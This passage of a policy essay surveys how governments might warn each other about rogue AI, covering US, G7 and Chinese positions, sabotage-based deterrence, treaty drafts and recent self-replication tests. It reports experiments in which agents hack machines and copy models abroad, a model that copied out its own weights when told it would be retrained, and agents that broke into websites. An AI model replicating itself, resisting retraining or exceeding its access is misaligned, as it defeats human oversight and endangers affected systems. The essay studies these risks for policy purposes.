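OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed the Paris Call and promised mechanisms for shutting down their models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text lacks enforcement power. The larger weakness for warnings between allies is that neither government at the core of the Hoover plan signed it.

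### How Washington and the G7 have put it

The US government's version of the position puts more weight on winning than on safety. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that restrictions would paralyse a very promising technology. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that summer, addressed some risks, but Kraus notes that it also said too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation.

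The tone was similar in 2026. On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). On the same day, six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* points out that nobody can enforce the accord, so the government has to rely on the companies' assurances. Zelikow and colleagues had wanted governments to be able to judge the dangers for themselves.

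At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called AI "almost completely good" and said that people had to manage its bad elements very carefully. But his government had already agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China. He objected to shared rules that might slow American companies, and governments can exchange warnings without slowing those companies.

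The G7's language has moved in the same direction. In 2023 its leaders backed a code of conduct that asked companies to test their models for dangers such as self-replication. Their June 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety." Kraus found that the main concerns in it were strain on power grids and being left out of a technological revolution.

He considers the Trump administration a major cause of this change, but not the only one. In late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election, France joined Germany and Italy in resisting European rules for general-purpose models. France had its own promising AI company, Mistral, to protect. So allies retreated from safety partly to gain a commercial advantage over one another, and having China as a common rival would not automatically reverse that.

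AI risk returned to the agenda at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026. Citing the rapid advance of frontier models, the G7 (2026) turned to its finance ministers and central bank governors. According to The Straits Times, they were to work with regulators and cybersecurity experts to examine the effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. These concerns are real, but finance ministries are not an obvious place for governments to report an escaped AI system.

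### How it looks from Beijing

Chinese state media describe the same policies as containment. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the Pax Silica signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security. It argues that a few countries cannot define the rules for a technology that concerns all humanity. Zelikow and colleagues had used "A Small Circle" as the heading for their core coalition.

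The Cairo Review argues that American policy has blocked a global safety regime, since none can work without China. In its account, American advocates of controlling computing power first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, then narrowed their attention to China. From October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, who prepared the ground for those restrictions, also wanted talks with Beijing about AI risk, so Chinese officials heard about shared danger from a government that was limiting their supply of chips. This helps to explain the scepticism Sullivan met, though it doesn't show that the warnings were insincere.

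It also claims that China's leading developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the army. That is only partly reassuring, because an army can use a civilian model. Zelikow and colleagues say that the Chinese military was using Llama 3, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. Their example is also a reason not to rely on chip controls alone, since the model came from an American company.

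Beijing's stated priorities are open-source AI, help for developing countries and a larger Chinese role in setting the rules. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). These aims suit China, which gains influence when other countries build on its free models. Open-source release also creates a safety risk, since nobody can recall a published model.

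EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit Xi also urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. This was only a speech, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in common rules. But Washington could test the offer without giving up much by proposing a narrow agreement.

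### How much safety the lead has bought

The size of the American lead depends on what is measured. The United States has five times China's share of the computing power in the top AI supercomputers, but the gap between models has sometimes been much smaller. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. By December, Zelikow and colleagues were already calling DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, impressive and thought the best model with published weights might be Chinese. In June 2026, two senior Republicans in Congress were warning that China was eroding America's lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*). This evidence doesn't give a reliable figure for today's lead, but a government would be unwise to plan on several years.

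A country can also suddenly lose its lead if someone steals the model weights. Zelikow and colleagues cite researchers at RAND, an American research institute, who thought companies could not reach the highest level of protection without substantial government help.

A company can't necessarily use its country's lead, either. If the developer in the example is nine months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American company, it can test for one extra month before it loses customers at home. To use the other eight months, the American companies would have to slow down together, through a law or an agreement among themselves. Amodei wants this kind of coordination, but the September accord doesn't require it, and Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Individual companies can still choose to be careful, but the US government has no policy of using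 the national lead for safety. The restrictions of June 2026 may make misuse by foreigners harder, but they don't make a model easier to control.

Even if everyone used the lead well, a Chinese company would reach the same abilities after nine months, perhaps with fewer precautions. The United States would then be safer only if it had used the time for something that outlasts the lead, such as defences against other people's models or safety methods it was willing to share with China. Zelikow and colleagues emphasise defences. Sharing safety methods with China would require the talks that this position puts off.

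Supporters can answer that a short lead is a reason to lengthen it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power, which implies that chip controls were working. The Cairo Review replies that DeepSeek built advanced models despite the controls, and that China might act against Taiwan, where the best chips are made, if it expected to lose the race. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, but they may still slow China down, and they may also make it more dangerous.

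They can also say that wasting the lead is a domestic failure that US policy could fix, and this seems right. The argument would be much stronger if Congress required companies to use part of the lead for testing. Until then, the lead gives the United States an opportunity to be careful but doesn't ensure that it will be.

### When the rogue system is on someone else's machines

Allies that control the chip supply can decide who buys new chips, but they can't switch off chips already running. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escapes and ends up running on servers in Singapore and Shanghai. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, and its government could have the local machines shut down within hours of a call from an ally. In Shanghai, only the Chinese authorities could do that. The allies could block the agent's traffic and repair their own systems, but if they broke into the Shanghai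 servers to stop it, China might see this as an attack.

An alliance also does not keep its members safe from each other's AI systems. OpenAI's agents broke into websites in 2026, including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

Supporters of the allied approach can answer part of this objection by pointing out that strong defences work wherever an intruder comes from, and that governments that trust each other can develop them faster. Two institutes that already test models together could also agree fairly quickly on what counts as an emergency and whom to tell, and could later offer China a procedure they had already tried.

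This is a good reason to begin with allies when the work involves secret test results or models trained to do harm, but a weaker reason to delay setting up a way to exchange emergency warnings with China. However well the allies had prepared, they could not shut down the machines in Shanghai.

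## The cases for deterrence and for a binding treaty

Deterrence and a binding treaty both offer a way to act inside a rival's territory, which alliances and dialogue do not. Deterrence relies on the threat of sabotage, while a treaty relies on agreed limits and inspections. Either would change what a government risks by admitting that it had lost control of an AI system.

### How mutual sabotage would work

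Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the Hoover essay, also co-wrote the main case for deterrence, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. The three describe a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to strike first because the other would strike back.

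They ask what happens when one state tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, before anyone else. If that state loses control of the system, its rivals are in danger. If it keeps control, they are still in danger, because it could use the system to develop weapons that overwhelm them. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect. They could do so in several ways, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as a ladder:

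1. Spying on the developer's staff, devices and messages.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with training so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

A state that expects rivals to wreck its project has little reason to start one.

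The threat works only if rivals can tell what to attack, so they need to know who is building what, where the computers are, and whether a site is developing a dangerous new system or just running a chatbot for customers. Hendrycks and colleagues think spies can find out most of this, since a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the Slack messaging program would let them spy on most AI companies. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Eventually an AI inspector might examine a site's code and report only whether the site was complying, which would reveal less than a human expert's visit.

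Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the strategic situation, because AI projects are much easier to attack than to defend. No data centre above ground can withstand a hypersonic missile. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it. Training runs also go wrong unpredictably, so sabotage could pass for an ordinary fault. This situation exists without a treaty, and leaders only need to recognise it. But they could make it more stable by building data centres away from cities and agreeing not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

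Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on keeping dangerous AI out of their hands. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, license their sale and send officials to check that the chips were still where the buyer said. Companies would protect their model weights from theft and block malicious users. These measures are aimed at people, but they could also help against a rogue AI, because it needs chips to run on and a government with a good register of chips would know where to look for it.

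### Where the threat could fail

Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an act that everyone would notice. Under MAIM, a state has to attack before the dangerous act, based on its judgement of where a project is heading. A company improving its chatbot and a company handing all its research over to AI systems might use the same building and the same chips, so it is unclear where the red line would be. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance. A state would then know what could happen to its project, but not what it must avoid doing. They appear to know this is unsolved, because they list defining thresholds among the problems with no neat technical answer.

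Some progress is also hard to see, because satellites can spot a huge data centre but not a better training method. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing their own research might compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a rival that took a month to confirm its suspicions would be responding to a project that had since made ten months' worth of normal progress. Hendrycks and colleagues propose more spying, combined with inspections that states accept to avoid sabotage. That would help with large sites, but wrecking a data centre does not delete copies of the model stored elsewhere.

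The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states would probably not need missiles, because cyberattacks can disable a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout". They also want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. But engineers who knew that a rival was ready to tamper with their work would have reason to suspect sabotage after every unexplained failure. They might blame a foreign government for a fault caused by their own misaligned AI, so MAIM would make attribution harder in the case where it matters most.

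Companies in both countries have kept training stronger models since Hendrycks and colleagues published their paper. Perhaps neither government sees these models as a bid for dominance, or perhaps the threat is too vague to restrain anyone. Outsiders can't tell, since successful covert sabotage would be secret. The paper makes a convincing case that data centres are very vulnerable, but leaders may know this about a project and still bet that nobody will attack it.

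Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the alternatives are worse. A secret American project to build superintelligence would be visible from space and would invite attack. They say a voluntary pause would fail because militaries want the abilities that are supposed to trigger it.

### Whether a state would admit to losing control

Under MAIM, a government's loss of control over its AI is itself a reason for rivals to sabotage the project, so reporting the loss could make that government a target. This risk would discourage a warning less if rivals were likely to find out anyway.

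Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government which admits to losing control of an AI faces a 20 per cent chance of sabotage by a rival. If it stays silent and the rival finds out, the chance is 60 per cent, because the rival now suspects a cover-up. When the rival has a 50 per cent chance of finding out, silence carries a 30 per cent risk of sabotage (0.5 × 0.6), so admitting the problem is safer. When the chance of discovery is only 10 per cent, the risk falls to 6 per cent and silence looks safer. The two options are equally risky when the chance of discovery is one in three. Better spying by the rival can therefore make admission more attractive. The rival might also help, which is a further reason to admit the problem that this calculation leaves out. But officials who hope to fix the problem quickly may convince themselves that nobody will notice.

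A rival's reaction to a warning would also depend on where the AI is. If it is still inside one data centre, a frightened rival might want to destroy that data centre. The government could remove the motive by cutting the power, but it would have to prove that it had done so. If the AI has already copied itself to servers in other countries, attacking the developer would achieve little and might destroy the records needed to find the copies, so a sensible rival would prefer to get information. The threat of sabotage therefore most discourages governments from warning early, when the AI is still contained and a warning would be most useful.

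States that accepted MAIM could reduce this problem by promising not to attack a project whose owner had reported a loss of control and stopped work. The promise would fit into the escalation ladders that Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss. However, a state that lost control of its AI would have to believe the promise during the emergency.

### What a treaty would limit

Most treaty proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adapts both. Governments would first set domestic rules requiring companies to give notice of their largest training runs, assess the risks and share safety test results. An International AI Agency would then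 harmonise these rules and check that countries followed them, first through monitoring and later through audits and inspections of data centres. It would also help countries share the benefits of AI.

Belfield's version of the NPT is a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a register, and auditors would check at random that its owner still had it. He thinks this could work because so few companies make the chips. Many steps in their production depend on one to three firms worldwide, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

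The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which Greminger supports, is a lighter proposal from an Indian think tank. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) describes a set of minimum safeguards against two dangers, AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that humans irreversibly lose control of, with no central regulator. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) lists its five parts:

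- an accord on what AI systems must never do
- common standards for identifying and managing the risks
- an international exchange for reports of incidents and near misses
- an insurance scheme that would require developers to meet safety standards
- a "two-key" rule, under which the developer and an independent body must both approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models

Others want to stop the most advanced AI training altogether. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI services running.

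They measure a training run by the number of basic arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. The table compares their limits with two existing models. It also shows the level at which Sundeep Waslekar, the compact's main author, would class a model as high-risk, according to ICT4Peace.

| Operations used in training | What they correspond to |
| --- | --- |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring above this level |
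| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues would ban training above this level |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | Waslekar's threshold for a high-risk model |

Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit training runs at least a hundred times smaller than those Waslekar wants countries to examine. They set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

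### Who would inspect, and why states would join

Under the draft halt, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval, at the site, for any training run between the two limits. They could examine the code and data but not take copies away. A technical body would coordinate their work under a council initially made up of the United States and China. Nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an unmonitored group would be too slow for a large illegal run.

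That protection would not last if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a run would need an eighty-first as many operations to reach the same ability, and those 16 chips could finish it in about nine days. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a limit on computing would fail without this ban.

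Belfield would offer states access to chips to encourage them to join. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly proposes that members receive technical support and deny high-end hardware to countries that stay out. Scher and colleagues would offer access to monitored AI hardware and sanction countries that refused to join. But they expect the United States and China to join mainly out of fear of extinction, and acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither was frightened enough. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would likewise let a core group begin before it applied to everyone.

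The compact gives more influence to countries that don't build frontier models. Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) points out that a country can set safety conditions for any AI system used in its market. A developer that wants customers in Brazil or South Africa would have to meet those countries' conditions. These countries could act without waiting for Washington, but their rules wouldn't cover a model still being tested, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. An escaped system could also operate in a country without market approval.

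GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that governments are already converging on testing models before release and reporting serious incidents. Its American example is an order Trump signed in June 2026. The order calls for a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and it rejects compulsory licensing. Agreement on the dangers is useful but falls far short of a binding limit.

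### Verification and enforcement

The obvious objection to a treaty is that somebody will cheat. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments could find through sales records, power use, spying and tips from employees. Governments would search for existing chips as well as track new ones, because each side would otherwise assume the other was hiding some. Scher and colleagues also think large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet, which is an argument for acting soon.

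Research is harder to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them. But they accept that a handful of people pursuing an unusual method on ordinary computers might escape notice. Their proposal would offer whistleblowers anonymity, legal protection and asylum to encourage them to report violations. Supervising researchers and computers this closely could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, far fewer people would hold far more power.

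One weakness of the draft is that a surprise inspection needs the agreement of every council member, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. A refusal would look suspicious, and the two countries could still spy on each other, but inspectors would have no right of entry in the cases where they were needed most.

The limits on training might also come too late. Scher and colleagues warned that once a company had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to supervise its use, which would be more intrusive. It is also much harder to check whether an existing model is doing something dangerous than whether someone is training a new one. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that some supervision of use is already needed.

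Enforcing a treaty eventually depends on force. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will break a treaty unless a threat backs it. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but would also allow members to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project they could not stop in other ways. The two positions therefore overlap. Supporters of deterrence want inspections so that states do not attack harmless projects, and supporters of a halt keep the option of sabotage in case inspections fail. A treaty would at least define violations in advance, which MAIM does not. But it would have to work almost perfectly. The NPT survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, whereas Scher and colleagues think a single uncontrolled superintelligence, built anywhere, could end humanity.

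### Whether a duty to notify would be kept

A treaty could oblige governments to warn each other about rogue AI, as a 1986 convention does for nuclear accidents. Under the draft halt, a government that discovers a training run above the limits must report it to the technical body and stop it. But this rule would not cover an escaped AI that isn't training anything. A treaty meant to provide warnings would have to require governments to report the escape itself.

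The compact's incident exchange is closer to what is needed, because it would include near misses and failures of safety measures. The GCSP article suggests a reporting deadline of about 72 hours for serious incidents, which would include stolen or leaked model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and a significant loss of control. That is reasonable for an investigation but very slow if an AI has escaped. In July, the UK AI Security Institute isolated the affected machines within an hour.

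Whether governments would keep such a promise depends partly on who caused the problem. A government surprised by a private company's rogue agent has a good reason to report it, since a rival that found out later might suspect the government of being involved. But if the agent escaped from the government's own secret military project, reporting it would reveal the project, so the government might stay silent despite its promise.

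Under the draft halt, a country that breaks the agreement may face sanctions or have to give up AI hardware. If governments expect the same treatment after an honest report, they will be even slower to report an escape. The treaty should therefore treat a country that promptly reports an escape more leniently than one that hides it, even when the escape reveals a violation. A country might exploit this leniency by breaking the rules and confessing once it had gained something. Negotiators could limit this by requiring the country to shut down the project before it qualified for leniency.

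A treaty could also help when a government kept quiet about a problem, because inspectors at a monitored site might notice it. The draft halt would also protect employees who reported activities that seriously risked human extinction. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China, but the same article doesn't require it to tell other members. A country such as Kenya, whose hospitals might be under attack, would need its own right to be told.

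## How close AI systems are to replicating and surviving on their own

What an escaped AI can do determines how much a country like Kenya would gain from a right to be told about it. If the AI still runs on its developer's machines, the developer can switch it off and inform other countries afterwards. If it can copy itself to computers abroad and keep the copies running, several governments have to act, and they need to know within hours. People who disagree about how much diplomatic effort rogue AI deserves often also disagree about how close AI systems are to having this ability.

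Discussions of AI self-replication tend to merge three claims: that a model can carry out the separate steps of self-replication in a test, that a model has fully replicated itself in the wild, and that nobody could remove a system once it was spreading. The evidence for the first claim is now strong. There is no public evidence for the second, and the third rests mostly on inference from how other malicious software behaves.

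### What a self-replicating AI has to do

To replicate and survive on its own, an AI has to obtain computing power, copy its weights, start the copy, and keep copies running while people try to remove them.

An AI system can obtain computing power by breaking into a machine powerful enough to run it, or by renting one with money it has earned or stolen. One Chinese model that Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* needed two data-centre processors, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent.

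Copying the weights is easy if the developer has published them. In a few of these tests, the agent worked out for itself that it could download the weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring its own copy. An agent built on a closed model such as Claude or GPT would first have to steal the weights from its developer.

To get the copy running, the AI must install the right software on an unfamiliar machine, start the model, and pass on the tools and instructions that make it an agent. The experiments of 2026 provide the least evidence about persistence, because nobody was trying to remove the copies.

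An AI that usually succeeds at each step of replicating itself can still fail to complete the full sequence most of the time. In an experiment that Clark describes on his website, an agent spotted weaknesses about 80 per cent of the time, exploited them about 53 per cent of the time, and then replicated in 88 per cent of cases with the help of ready-made tools. It completed the whole sequence about 37 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88). Another step that worked half the time would halve that rate.

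### What models have done in tests

Early tests gave the AI most of what it needed to replicate. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* describes a study at Fudan University in China, in which researchers told two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to copy themselves. The researchers supplied suitable tools, and the models didn't have to break into anything. Meta's model made a working copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's did so in nine of ten.

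The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) became the baseline for later work. It divides replication into the four abilities above and tests them with 20 families of tasks. According to Air and colleagues, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. A real intruder might not get ten attempts, because failed ones could alert the victim. RepliBench also scored each task separately, so no model had to carry out the whole sequence.

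The institute later reported that the success rate on its replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. It cautioned that these results might not carry over to real-world conditions, and it had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". They found two relevant studies and counted one as evidence for it and the other, RepliBench, as evidence against. But they covered only systems available up to mid-2025, and later experiments were more demanding.

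In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the security lab Palisade Research published the first test they knew of that combined breaking into a machine with copying a model onto it. An agent had to find a flaw in a website, use it to take over the machine running the site, install a model there and check that the copy answered questions. The table shows the results for most of the models.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
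| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

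The 81 per cent figure measures how well one AI can set up another, because the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and installed a copy of Qwen instead. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Breaking in was also easier than making a working copy. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies, so most of the later improvement was in copying and running the model.

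In a separate run, Air and colleagues gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

Each target had a single simple flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. Air and colleagues also told the agent which machine to attack. They did not test whether it could find machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough, which they think would be the main obstacle in the real world.

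In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic security researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether an AI could instead use cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. A small model set up a working AI on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also ran a larger model across 15 linked television boxes, which cost about $55 each.

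That larger model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that rate, a 20,000-token task would take about 14 hours.

Anthropic tested the full sequence on eight simulated Android devices with a maintenance connection left open. GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device it reached. It spread to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. As Tom's Hardware points out, models small enough to fit on these devices can't yet replicate reliably.

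Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Copies may also learn from each other. 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* reports that new copies' success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when Anthropic gave them the records of earlier copies.

While these results were improving, the companies gave autonomous replication less weight in their rules. Anthropic once required stronger safeguards for models that reached a replication threshold, but it dropped that threshold from the 2026 version of its safety policy. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that doesn't delay releases. A government that wants early notice of a model's ability to replicate would have to ask the companies for it.

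### Whether a model would try

Most of these tests measure ability, and a model that can replicate may have no reason to. Some experiments have produced a motive. Air and colleagues cite one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would soon be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. Another study found that more than half the models tested tried to replicate when under pressure to keep a service running.

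A model can also spread malware rather than copies of itself. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents with competing goals in a shared programming job released self-copying malware against each other. These situations were artificial, so it is hard to say how often a deployed model would do the same, but they show that an AI could start to spread as a side effect of an ordinary task.

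An AI could replicate without a motive of its own if a person directed it to. Outside experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that they worried more about criminals using AI agents than about AI escaping human control on its own. A criminal who released a self-replicating agent might be unable to stop it, so misuse could lead to a loss of control.

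### No confirmed case in the wild

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not replicate. In Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, Dean Ball notes that their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers and that they did not try to find replacement computing power. Somebody could have stopped them by unplugging the machines. Ball calls the agents rogue but not "sovereign".

In November, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report by Ben Hayum on "sovereign agents", which would obtain their own computing power, replicate across networks, and resist attempts to shut them down. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) contrasted agents that go rogue on a task with sovereign agents, which never stop.

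Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control* lists three ways Hayum thinks an agent could become sovereign. A person could tell it to survive, it could receive a task so long or so hard that it never finishes, or it could conclude that continuing to exist is the best way to complete its mission. Hayum wants developers and government agencies to test for this in secure environments, and he wants the United States to prepare in case prevention fails.

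Hayum's nearest real example is Conway, a platform launched in February 2026. Its developers claimed to have built an AI that could cover its own expenses, reproduce and evolve without people. Hayum notes that agents had limited abilities at the time, so Conway is evidence that somebody wants to build a sovereign agent, but not that anyone has succeeded.

ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* argues that the remaining gap is "procurement, not research". A self-sovereign agent would have to earn money, control its own funds, buy computing power and replicate, and a company can already buy the tools for each. This probably understates the difficulty, because an agent has to do all four together for months and recover when one breaks. For the same reason, Clark's agent failed more often than its separate scores would suggest.

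Rumours of rogue AI can spread without evidence. In November 2026, several American organisations, including Microsoft and the aviation regulator, suffered computer failures. The homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* found only ordinary explanations, such as a router installation and a software bug, and no evidence of malicious AI.

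### Whether anyone could remove a spreading system

Some published models are already impossible to remove, in the sense that no one could ever delete every copy. It matters more whether defenders can delete running copies faster than new ones appear.

Suppose each copy of an AI system tries once an hour to create another. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33 per cent success rate, a copy would produce a new one about every three hours. If real defences cut the success rate to one in a thousand, it would need about six weeks. Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time companies take to detect an intruder. A copy that lasted ten days could make 240 attempts, so on these assumptions the system would spread if more than about 1 in 240 succeeded, and would otherwise die out. Nobody has measured that success rate on the real internet.

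Palisade's own simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours under the more alarming assumption that the supply of weakly defended targets is unlimited. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the researchers call this figure an upper limit.

Ordinary malware gives some idea of how widely a self-replicating AI system could spread. The Mirai botnet infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and more than 600,000 at its peak, according to ifeng's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted together against four botnets that had infected over 3 million devices. So botnets of that size can exist without advanced AI, and governments can disrupt them.

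But those four botnets had human operators, who rented out access to the devices. Investigators can look for the operators and the machines they use to send commands. An AI that carried its own weights would have neither, which is the best reason to think it would be harder to stop.

A replicator on cheap devices would also be slow and conspicuous. Zhou and Freeman expect its numbers to take days to double. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* explains that it would have to choose between speed and stealth, because sending several gigabytes to each new device leaves a visible trace. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine in data centres that run AI. An intruder could hide its traffic better there than on a smart oven, though it would also face more professional defenders.

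Removing a spreading AI could involve several governments almost from the start, since the Palisade agent put working copies in three foreign countries in less than three hours. Current evidence doesn't show that removal would be impossible.

### Amodei's forecast and the replies

The botnet that Dario Amodei warned of in his September essay would be a much larger event. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*, he put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and introduced the forecast with the words "it is my worry". His period of 6 to 12 months runs from March to September 2027. He feared what AI could become able to do, but he gave no probability that it would happen.

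Many security specialists were doubtful. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News in *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet consists of many networks using equipment from different manufacturers, with "no central switch to flip". John Thickstun of Cornell University added that an AI would need enormous computing power, and that advanced chips are scarce.

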